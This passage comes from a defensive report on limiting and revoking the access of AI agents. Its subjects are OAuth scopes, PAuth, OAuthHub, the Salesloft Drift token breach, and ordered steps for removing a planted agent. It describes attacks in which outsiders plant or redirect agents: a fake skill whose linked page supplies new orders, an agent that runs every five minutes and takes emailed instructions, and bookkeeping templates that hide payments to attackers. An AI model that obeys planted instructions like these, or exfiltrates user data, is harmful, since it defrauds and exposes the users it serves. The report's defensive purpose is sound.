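| Unattended actions | What the agent can send, change, delete or buy without asking | Partly tested. Yan's participants set rules for such actions, but mostly chose to be asked and then approved too much |
| Who can change the instructions | Whether the user, a colleague or an outside publisher can give the agent new orders, and whether the user will hear about it | Only proposed |
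| Expiry | The date on which access ends unless the user renews it | Only proposed. Conleash cannot yet express a limit such as "allow for today" |

The most important untested item may be who can change the agent's instructions. Even if every other detail is accurate at installation, an outsider can later give the agent a new task, as AIR did by replacing a page that its fake skill linked to. A screen could warn people about such links only if the service checked what the agent loads from elsewhere.

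A strange request could be easier to spot from its schedule. Someone who wants a weekly summary has no obvious need for an agent that runs every five minutes, as AgentForger's did. An attacker could choose a more ordinary schedule, but would then wait longer for the agent to carry out new orders.

Six items are a lot to read for someone trying to work, and the Android study suggests many people would skip them. The screen could therefore start with one sentence about the greatest risk, such as "This agent can read your mail and send messages without asking you, and its publisher can change what it does." The other details could go below. Researchers would still need to test whether people notice that sentence, and whether they refuse the agent when given a persuasive reason to install it.

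An expiry date on an agent's access could help even people who don't read permission requests, provided that the account provider enforces the date and does not renew access automatically. It would end the access of an agent that its user had forgotten, but it would not stop an agent from copying a mailbox on its first day.

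## Limiting what a grant allows

Even a user who reads the whole consent screen can only accept or refuse the scopes it lists, which are usually much broader than the task requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a named supplier. The bank's scope permits transfers in general, so the agent can pay anyone, up to the account's limit.

### Why a scope is broader than a task

The bank could offer a narrower scope, such as transfers of up to $500, but the agent could still pay $499 to a stranger. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) that narrower scopes cannot solve the problem. A scope permits a kind of operation, while a task needs one operation with particular details. The bank would need a separate scope for every combination of recipient and amount, and sometimes nobody knows the amount in advance. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card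 balance, the agent has to look up the balance first.

Mail and files have the same problem. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and judged that 50 requested more access than they needed. They inferred most of these needs from the apps' descriptions, so the number is partly a matter of judgement. Often the developer had no better option. Uber wants the dates of users' flights to offer them rides, but Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations, so Uber has to ask for permission to read all of a user's mail.

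A broad grant also removes later chances to object. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a draft for the group that maintains OAuth, that an action within an existing grant triggers no new approval. An agent can therefore have valid authority for an irreversible action that no person has approved. If the agent asks for permission later, the user may be unable to tell the request from phishing. In their example, a user tells an agent on Monday to plan a picnic, and on Tuesday a consent screen asks for permission to book parks without mentioning the picnic.

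Agents that connect to tools through MCP still rely on ordinary scopes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent's software should request only the scopes it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a request. For example, an agent that can read files but needs to change one would send its user back to the consent screen. The new request should include the old scopes so the agent doesn't lose access it needs for other work. As a result, an agent's access tends to grow over a long task.

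### Rich Authorization Requests

Rich Authorization Requests is an extension to OAuth, published in May 2023, that lets an app describe in detail the access it wants. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) uses a payment as its main example. For a $100 payment to a supplier, the app would send the amount, the currency, and the supplier's name and account number. The account provider would show these details on the consent screen and associate them with the access token. The bank would then check the payment against the approved details and reject a $499 payment to a stranger.

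Developers can also use the extension to name resources, for instance to let an app read one folder but change only one file in it. They have to group such permissions carefully, because a single entry that lists reading and writing for both contacts and photos permits all four combinations. To permit only reading contacts and writing photos, they need a separate entry for each.

Each service defines its own request format, so there is no general way to tell whether one request is broader than another. According to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), apps also lack a standard way to find out which formats a service accepts. Developers have to get this information separately, which is awkward for an agent that encounters a new service mid-task. The draft would let services publish their formats and reply to an insufficient request with the details they require.

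Few services accept such requests so far. Moore (2026), in *RFC 9396*, found decent support in the software that issues tokens, but described adoption by other services as "still nascent" outside payments and digital credentials. Some open banking services use the extension, according to Ping Identity's *OAuth rich authorization requests*. Auth0, which provides sign-in systems for other companies, can show the details on a consent screen but checks only the type of request. Its customers have to write their own code to check the amount and recipient.

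Support for the extension is also missing in Microsoft Entra, where consent phishing has done much of its damage. Thakker (2024), in *Dynamic scope / claims for OAuth2 / OIDC flows using EntraID*, asked on Microsoft's question forum whether Entra could show users one specific operation, such as renaming a file, and a moderator replied that Entra did not support the extension. That answer is two years old. Adding support in Entra would matter more than in most services because Entra issues the tokens for mail and files in Microsoft 365. MCP's authorisation rules do not list the extension among the standards they use.

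The open-source identity server Keycloak (2026) has a simpler experimental feature, a scope that carries a value such as a project number or the name of a bank account. An agent could then get access to only the savings account. *Specifications implemented*, Red Hat's list of the standards in its build of Keycloak, does not include Rich Authorization Requests.

Even with full support, the user would have to approve exact values in advance. A task with several payments, or with an amount that depends on an earlier step, would still need several approvals.

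### PAuth, which turns the task into the permission

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which the user's description of the task serves as the permission. In their example, the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user reviews the task and signs it digitally, so that the agent cannot alter the text. Both banks receive the signed task.
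2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program, in a restricted language with little more than tool calls, conditions and arithmetic. The model has no access to web pages or other outside data, where an attacker could hide instructions. If it cannot produce a valid program in three attempts, the bank pre-approves nothing.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the bank's own action. If *b* is the balance reported by Citi, Chase's rule is to allow a transfer of *b*/4 from the user to Citi, provided that *b* > 1,000.
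4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signed record of how it produced that figure.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and passes on the signed record. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 > 1,000 and 1,200/4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If the agent tries to pay $301 or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user about that payment. In the supplier example, the bank would also question a $499 payment to a stranger, even if nobody had set a spending limit.

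The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition, and PAuth caught all of them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without extra approval. After the researchers reworded the vague ones, all 100 did. Many of the vague tasks left out a detail or referred the agent to another document. In one, the agent had to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, which weren't named.

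A bank can easily spot a wrong amount once it has the right rule, but turning ordinary language into that rule is harder. Two of the researchers checked the rules for all 100 tasks and found them correct, but the reworded tasks were unusually clear, and real users may write less clearly.

PAuth also lets the user approve a call that departs from the task, and the user may say yes when prompted, as participants in Yan's experiment often did. PAuth's users should see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, but the test did not measure this.

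PAuth assumes that users carefully review every task, that the screen shows them the real text, and that each server's model translates it correctly. It also assumes each server reports its own data truthfully, so that Chase can rely on Citi's figure for the balance. Every server involved has to receive the whole task, so Chase would also learn about anything else the user asked for in the same message. Translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task in the tests, and each server's operator has to pay for its own.

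PAuth suits payments better than the open-ended work of many persistent agents. A server cannot predict what a language model will choose or write, so PAuth asks the user to confirm the values the model produces. An agent that answers routine email would probably need approval for every reply.

### OAuthHub, which filters data before an app receives it

OAuthHub, the system that Li and colleagues built, reduces the data an app receives without requiring changes from Google or Microsoft. It runs on the user's device, as a browser extension or a phone app, and holds the broad grant itself. For Uber, it would fetch the user's mail, pick out flight confirmations, extract the dates and send Uber only those. The developer has to declare beforehand both these steps and when the app needs the data. OAuthHub can also restrict the changes an app makes, for example by letting a note-taking app save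 files only in one folder.

Filtering can remove most of the data. The researchers asked 18 students to write filters for typical apps, then tested the filters on a collection that included 500 of the researchers' own emails. On average, the email filters removed 96% of the messages.

OAuthHub works only while the user's device is on. That would be enough for most of the 218 apps the researchers examined, which needed data at installation, when the user did something, or on a schedule. Only six had to respond to other people's actions at unpredictable times. Persistent agents may need to do so more often, since some start whenever an email arrives.

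Users also have to trust OAuthHub with full access to their accounts. A browser extension that can access several services would be attractive for attackers to buy or hijack.

Li and colleagues also surveyed 100 people in the US about three apps. For each app, participants saw either the usual OAuth request or OAuthHub's narrower one. They answered a question about what the request allowed and rated how likely they were to accept it.

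| App and narrower request | Understood the usual request | Understood the narrower request | Fall in the share unlikely to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom: calendar events with Zoom links | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber: flight dates from email | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability: limited access to Google Drive | 91% | 96% | 78% |

For Zoom, the share of people who said they were unlikely to accept fell from 42.5% to 12%. Participants' comments suggest that the usual requests put them off by being too broad. One objected that Uber did not need all of their emails, some of which were confidential. Only about 50 people saw each version, so the differences in understanding amount to a few people.

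These results are more encouraging than those of the Android study, but the survey drew attention to the request, and participants were not trying to get anything done. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they want to use a service.

### Simpler limits

Services can also restrict agents without interpreting a task or filtering data. Read-only access, for instance, prevents an agent from sending false invoices or deleting files. How well it protects the data depends on where the agent runs. If the agent runs on an attacker's server, the attacker gets whatever it reads, but an agent inside ChatGPT still needs a way to send the data out.

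When reading and writing require separate grants, a user can approve one and wait to see whether the other is necessary. OAuthHub would let someone allow Zoom to read their calendar at installation, and wait until they first schedule a meeting through Zoom to allow it to change the calendar. Separate scopes, such as Microsoft's for reading and sending mail, help less when an app requests both on one screen, because the user normally has to accept or refuse them together.

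A list of approved recipients would stop the $499 payment to a stranger, which the $500 limit would allow. Restricting email to colleagues works better against theft than against the spread of an attack. The Conleash prototype can restrict recipients in this way.

Access needs to expire a fixed time after the user approves it, even if the agent is still using it. According to Li and colleagues, most providers withdraw an app's access only after about six months without use, and a few never withdraw it. An agent that runs every morning would never go unused for that long. The account provider can also decline to issue a refresh token, so that the agent soon has to ask the user again.

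A service could also require a second approval before an agent runs unattended. At first, a new agent would have access only while its user was present. A few days later, the service could show the user what the agent had done and ask whether it may continue on its own. MCP's rules currently allow an agent's software to request lasting access together with its other scopes.

Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter check for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. The user would approve the exact details of the action, and the service would verify them before carrying it out. This would be tedious for every calendar entry, but it seems reasonable for a first payment to a new supplier.

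### When the attacker writes the task

Matching permissions to a task protects the user only if the task serves the user, and with a planted agent, the attacker writes the task. Suppose a template for a bookkeeping agent includes an instruction to pay $499 to the attacker's account under a supplier's name. PAuth would turn that instruction into an exact rule, and the bank would make the payment without prompting the user. Rich Authorization Requests would show the attacker's account number on the consent screen, but few people would recognise it as wrong.

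Filtering can also help an attacker. An app could use OAuthHub to receive only password-reset emails, which are far more useful to a thief than most other emails. The survey suggests that a narrow request could make victims more willing to accept, if the app had a plausible reason for it. Li and colleagues designed OAuthHub for well-intentioned developers and leave automatic detection of malicious requests to future work.

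PAuth requires the user to review and sign the task, so a careful person could notice the payment, but someone who trusts the template may sign anyway.

Limiting permission to the task still makes a planted agent less flexible. Under PAuth, the signed task would not include the instructions that AgentForger's agent received by email, so acting on them should trigger permission prompts. To avoid these prompts, the attacker would have to include each payment or recipient in the original text, where the victim might see it.

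Other limits apply no matter who wrote the task, as long as neither the agent nor its author can change them. Sharma and colleagues treat these limits as a separate layer that can work alongside PAuth. For example, an administrator might cap payments at $500, while PAuth ensures that an agent with a $100 task pays only $100. The $500 cap is too loose to hold an honest agent to its task, but it still limits the payments an agent can make when its task is malicious.

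| Who sets the limit | Example | What a planted agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Access to one folder for 30 days | Copy that folder |
| Administrator | No email to outside addresses without a manager's approval | Send colleagues a phishing link |
| Service | A delay before the first payment to a new recipient | Pay the new recipient if nobody objects in time |

Limits that users set themselves are the easiest for an attacker to get around, because someone persuaded to install an agent can also be persuaded to give it access to another folder. After AgentForger, it would also be safer for the bank or mail provider to keep such limits on a page that agents cannot operate.

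Administrators need a way to apply their limits to each action an agent takes. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard way for MCP servers to check the details of a tool call against a policy before running the tool. A payment server could then check whether the policy allows a $499 payment to a particular recipient, regardless of the agent's task. Keycloak has added experimental support for the more general standard the proposal builds on.

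A limit on each payment should be combined with a limit on the total. With only a $500 limit per payment, an agent that ran every five minutes, as AgentForger's did, could make 288 payments of $499 in a day and take $143,712. A list of approved suppliers would block all of them, unless the attacker had first persuaded someone to add the receiving account to the list.

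## Removing an agent and everything it was given

Even a tightly limited agent keeps its access until that access expires or someone revokes it. Deleting the agent may not be enough, because anyone who has its tokens can use them without the agent. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies that had connected their accounts to a chat agent called Drift.

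### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. They had approved this access through OAuth, and Drift stored the resulting tokens.

The attackers stole tokens from those existing grants rather than tricking users into approving new ones, so this was not consent phishing, and a better consent screen would not have helped. The cleanup was similar to that for consent phishing, though, because the attackers had working tokens and did not need anyone's password.

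*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) is Google's account of the breach. Salesloft traces the breach to March in its announcements in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers get into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code |
| Date not published | They get into Drift's cloud servers and take customers' OAuth tokens |
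| August 8 to 18 | They use the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | They read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens |
| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of email tokens and warns that every Drift connection may be at risk |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
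| September 16 | Drift comes back online |

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The number of victims is probably between 22 and 700, since some organisations on Google's list may have lost nothing and others may not have disclosed that they were affected.

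Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens centrally, so customers did not have to find and delete their own grants. Google told CyberScoop that the attacks then stopped. Salesloft also replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. But customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, long-lived credentials that they managed themselves, had to revoke those keys at each service.

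The first response was too narrow. Salesloft initially said that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google later found that the attackers had also used the email tokens, and only then revoked them and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. Those tokens had apparently remained valid for several days after August 20.

In its first notice, Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce right away. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the breach, later dated the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Anyone who reconnected immediately therefore gave Drift new tokens before the intrusion ended. There is no published report that the attackers stole any of these new tokens, and Salesforce later disabled the connection.

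### What revocation could not recover

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its losses. The attackers entered its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how it organised its records and how much they could download at once. On August 17, they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes.

Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on August 23. Revoking the tokens stopped the attackers from taking more data, but they still had what they had already copied.

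Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. It could not replace credentials issued by other companies, so it urged customers to change any credentials they had shared in a support case.

Larsen and colleagues report that the attackers searched the stolen data for such secrets, including passwords and keys to other cloud services. On August 9, before they got into Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers tested an API token that belonged to one of Cloudflare's customers. The test failed because the token was no longer valid. Cloudflare suspects that the token may have come from another Drift victim.

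Replacing a stolen key makes the copy useless, but there is no way to do the same for a customer's phone number or for a draft merger agreement that a planted agent has copied.

### What each step ends

Someone who finds a malicious app or agent can take several steps that sound alike but have different effects.

| Step | What it ends | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the password | New sign-ins with the old password | Open sessions, the app's tokens and the grant |
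| Ending sessions | Sign-ins that are already open in browsers and on devices | The app's tokens and the grant |
| Revoking a refresh token | The app's ability to exchange that token for new access tokens | Access tokens it already has, and sometimes the grant |
| Deleting a grant | One approval, and normally the refresh tokens based on it | Access tokens the app already has, and other people's grants |
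| Disabling an app | The app's ability to get new tokens for anyone in the tenant | Access tokens it already has |

Providers differ in the details, and some combine these steps. On a personal account, deleting the grant is usually the most useful step. On a work account, an administrator should also disable the app, because colleagues may have approved it too, and a victim who still believes the attacker's story may approve it again.

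These steps can remove too much access when a planted agent works through a legitimate app. AgentForger's agent used OpenAI's own application, so an administrator who disabled that application would have cut off everyone's ChatGPT connections. It would have been better to stop the agent inside ChatGPT first, then decide whether the victim's connections needed replacing.

An access token can keep working after its app is disabled, depending on how services check it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In the first, the token is only a reference, and the mail service checks it with the account provider each time an app presents it, so the provider can revoke it immediately. In the second, the token contains everything the mail service needs, including the permissions and the expiry time, so the service can check it without contacting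 the provider. If the provider revokes the grant, the token still works until it expires, unless the provider has another way to notify the service.

On the social network Bluesky, how quickly an app loses access depends on the server, according to AT Protocol's *OAuth Improvements*. When someone revokes an app's access on an independently run server, the app's access and refresh tokens both stop working immediately. On Bluesky's own servers, the refresh token stops at once, but an access token can last up to 15 minutes. The interface doesn't explain this well, so someone who has just pressed "revoke" could easily assume that the app is already locked out.

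### Standards for ending access early

Under the OAuth revocation standard, an app can tell the provider that it no longer needs a token, for instance after the user logs out or uninstalls the app. Providers that follow the standard must let apps revoke refresh tokens and should let them revoke access tokens. When an app revokes a refresh token, the provider should also revoke all access tokens from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens.

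Under the standard "OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (Lodderstedt et al.), the request to cancel an app's tokens has to come from the app itself, and an attacker's app won't make that request. The standard was not intended as a defence against stolen tokens. It is more useful to an honest AI service, which can cancel a connector's tokens when a user removes the connector.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard that lets one service notify another that a person's or agent's access should change. For example, if a company's identity provider discovers that an attacker has taken over an account, it sends a message to the company's file service, which can end the session immediately instead of waiting for it to expire. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users" as well as devices, sessions and applications,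 so agents fit within it.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) finalized CAEP in September 2025, along with the Shared Signals Framework, which carries its messages. It named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had adopted them. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that eight implementations, including ones from Google, IBM, Okta and SailPoint, communicated successfully in a compatibility test a month later.

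A feature may be unavailable to most customers even after a successful test. Google's *Available in closed beta* (2025) offered Google Workspace's receiver for these messages only to selected customers and partners. Google's developer guide also marks the feature as beta. The message described in the guide ends a session, which does not necessarily delete an app's grant.

The detailed rules meant to make different products work together are also unfinished. The working group decided in September 2026 to correct them and restart the 75-day review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

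CAEP also depends on someone noticing the problem. With it, Cloudflare might have learned of the Drift breach before August 23, but the attackers had finished copying data before Salesloft revoked anything.

### What agents still lack

The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" when one agent passes its authority to another. An agent planning a trip might give a second agent a narrower token for booking hotels, and the second might pass an even narrower one to a third. With some kinds of token, an agent can do this without contacting the account provider, which then has no record of the extra tokens. If the user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear way to stop the others immediately, according to the paper.

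The paper proposes using the Shared Signals Framework to notify services of a revocation, along with a newer protocol that lets an identity provider order another service to end a user's session. Both would need wide adoption to work, since a service that does not receive the message may keep accepting the token.

South also suggests limiting how many operations an agent can perform before its credential stops working. Time limits work poorly for agents because an agent can do so much in an hour. A cap of 50 operations would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the agent, provided it could not renew its own credential. A single operation can still be very harmful, as the three-minute export from Cloudflare shows.

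The paper distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. An agent without a valid token may still be registered with several services, which might trust it again if it obtained a new token. South wants organisations to treat a retired agent much like a departing employee. The identity provider would delete the agent's identity and tell every connected service to remove its permissions. An experimental extension to an existing standard for managing staff accounts would give agents their own type of record, which an administrator could delete just like a staff account.

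### How detection time and token life add up

Suppose a planted agent runs every five minutes, and someone finds it after 24 hours and revokes its refresh token, but its access token works for one more hour. At 12 runs an hour, the agent runs 288 times before anyone finds it and 12 times afterwards, about 300 in total.

More generally, if *D* is the time until someone finds the agent, *T* is the remaining life of its access token and *I* is the time between runs, the agent runs about (*D* + *T*) / *I* times.

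| Time until someone finds the agent | Remaining life of its access token | Approximate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 300 |
| 24 hours | 15 minutes | 291 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 60 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 |

If detection takes a day, cutting the token's remaining life from an hour to 15 minutes prevents only nine runs, while finding the agent within an hour prevents 276. Shorter token lifetimes matter more when detection is fast, because half of the 24 runs in the fourth row happen after someone has found the agent.

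The example assumes that nobody can stop the agent itself, which is realistic if it runs on the attacker's server. If it runs inside ChatGPT or another service that the victim controls, pausing it should immediately prevent new runs, whatever its token allows.

The number of runs is only a rough measure of harm. An agent may copy the most valuable files on its first run and find nothing new in the next 299. Fast detection is better at preventing harm that takes time, such as a conversation with the finance department that ends in a false invoice.

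### What to remove, and in what order

An agent can leave more behind than an ordinary app. The steps below are in a sensible order for removing one that runs on a service the victim controls.

1. **Schedule.** Pause the agent and everything that can start it. AgentForger's agent had twelve schedules.
2. **Instructions.** Save a copy, along with the agent's settings, memory and logs. They may show who planted it, what it read and where it sent the data.
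3. **Child identities.** Disable whatever can create more agents, then the agents it has already created. In Entra, that means starting with the blueprint principal, whose right to create agents nobody can revoke separately.
4. **Connectors and tokens.** Disconnect the agent's accounts in the AI service, then check each account provider for grants and tokens that remain.
5. **Messages and rules.** Look for mail-forwarding rules, shared links, calendar invitations and scheduled messages that the agent created. Warn anyone who received a message from it.
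6. **Exposed credentials.** Replace passwords and keys that it could have read.
7. **Memory and the agent itself.** Delete both, including any memory that other agents share, since it may contain the attacker's instructions.

The order of removal matters because an agent that still has access can undo earlier steps. If someone resets a database password while the agent can read their mailbox, it may read the email with the reset link. If they delete one agent while its parent is still active, the parent can create another. The order also matters because deleting an agent before saving its instructions may erase the only list of places where it sent data.

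Forwarding rules are easy to miss because the mail provider runs them. A rule that sends a copy of every invoice to an outside address keeps working after the agent is removed and its token is revoked. An outsider also keeps access to any folder the agent shared with them.

If the agent runs on the attacker's server, as a BluePhishing agent would, the victim cannot pause it or delete its memory. Cleanup then has to start with the identity and the grant, and any investigation has to rely on the account provider's logs.

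Cloudflare's response to the Drift breach covered several of these steps. It disabled Drift's user account, revoked its credentials and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions. It also disconnected all other outside services from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new credentials. The breach began at one supplier, but the attackers might have found credentials for any of those services in the stolen data.

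Reconnecting should come last, after someone has found and fixed the cause. For a planted agent, the cause may be a template that colleagues are still using, or a hijacked account that can create the agent again.

### Expiry by default or revocation on demand

Revocation on demand works only when someone knows the grant exists, and people forget many of the grants they approve. In April 2026, the web hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, a maker of AI office tools. Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email* reports that a Vercel employee had earlier given Context.ai broad access to a Google Workspace account. The token from that grant still worked, and attackers used it to reach Vercel's internal systems.

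The same article cites a survey by Material Security, which sells a product that monitors OAuth grants. In the survey, 80% of security leaders called unmanaged OAuth grants a significant or critical risk, and 45% did nothing to monitor them at scale.

Expiry by default would end forgotten access without anyone having to look for it. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2025) proposed a standard way for a provider to tell an app when its access will end. In its example, a user approves an app for 30 days, and the app must use its refresh token at least once every seven days. Like the inactivity limits that most providers already have, the seven-day limit would never affect an agent that runs every five minutes. The 30-day limit would end the agent's access however often it ran, although by then it could have run 8,640 times.

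Watson's draft would also allow different time limits for different scopes. Someone could let an app use their account for sign-in indefinitely but read their calendar for only a month. For a persistent agent, it would make sense to set the shortest limits on the scopes that could do the most harm while nobody is watching, such as sending mail.

The drawback of a 30-day limit is that users would see more consent requests. Someone with three agents, each connected to five accounts, would have to renew 15 grants a month, or 180 a year. In Security Point Break's *The OAuth Access was Approved. But the AI Agent Chaos was Not* (2026), Aaron Parecki, a longtime OAuth contributor, explains that developers ask once and remember the answer because they don't want to bother users every time. Today's grants last a long time because of that choice.

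Expiry can also interrupt useful work. In a November 2025 discussion of Watson's draft on the OAuth mailing list, Parecki argued that an app should receive the expiry date so it can prompt the user to renew in time. Otherwise it might stop working until the user noticed. Madden (2025) questioned the benefit, asking whether someone who used an app often enough to see the warning wouldn't also notice when it stopped. Max Gerber replied that he used some automated connections every day but hardly ever opened the service that ran them, so a lapse would leave his colleagues without data until he fixed it. Madden accepted that the warning could be useful, though he would have preferred the provider to send it.

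Many persistent agents are like Gerber's connections in that their users rarely need to open them, so a renewal notice would probably have to arrive by email. Attackers could imitate that email, and a message saying that an assistant will stop working tomorrow unless its owner approves it again is an excellent lure for consent phishing. A safer notice would contain no link and ask the user to open their account settings.

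At work, managing access centrally could avoid many of these prompts. Parecki (2026) says that repeated OAuth approvals "completely break down at scale" for agents, and favours Cross App Access, which he has helped develop. The identity provider could keep renewing short-lived access until an administrator withdrew approval, so expiry would cause users little trouble. But it would also renew access for a planted agent that an administrator had approved by mistake, so someone would still need to review the list of agents periodically.

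People with personal accounts have no administrator to do this. Ashley Rose, chief executive of the security company Living Security, proposed in an interview with Security Point Break that they receive a quarterly statement of every app with access to their accounts, like a bank statement. Four reviews a year would be easier than 180 separate renewals. If apps also lost access automatically unless the user chose to keep them, a forgotten agent would be cut off within about three months, even if its owner never opened the statement.
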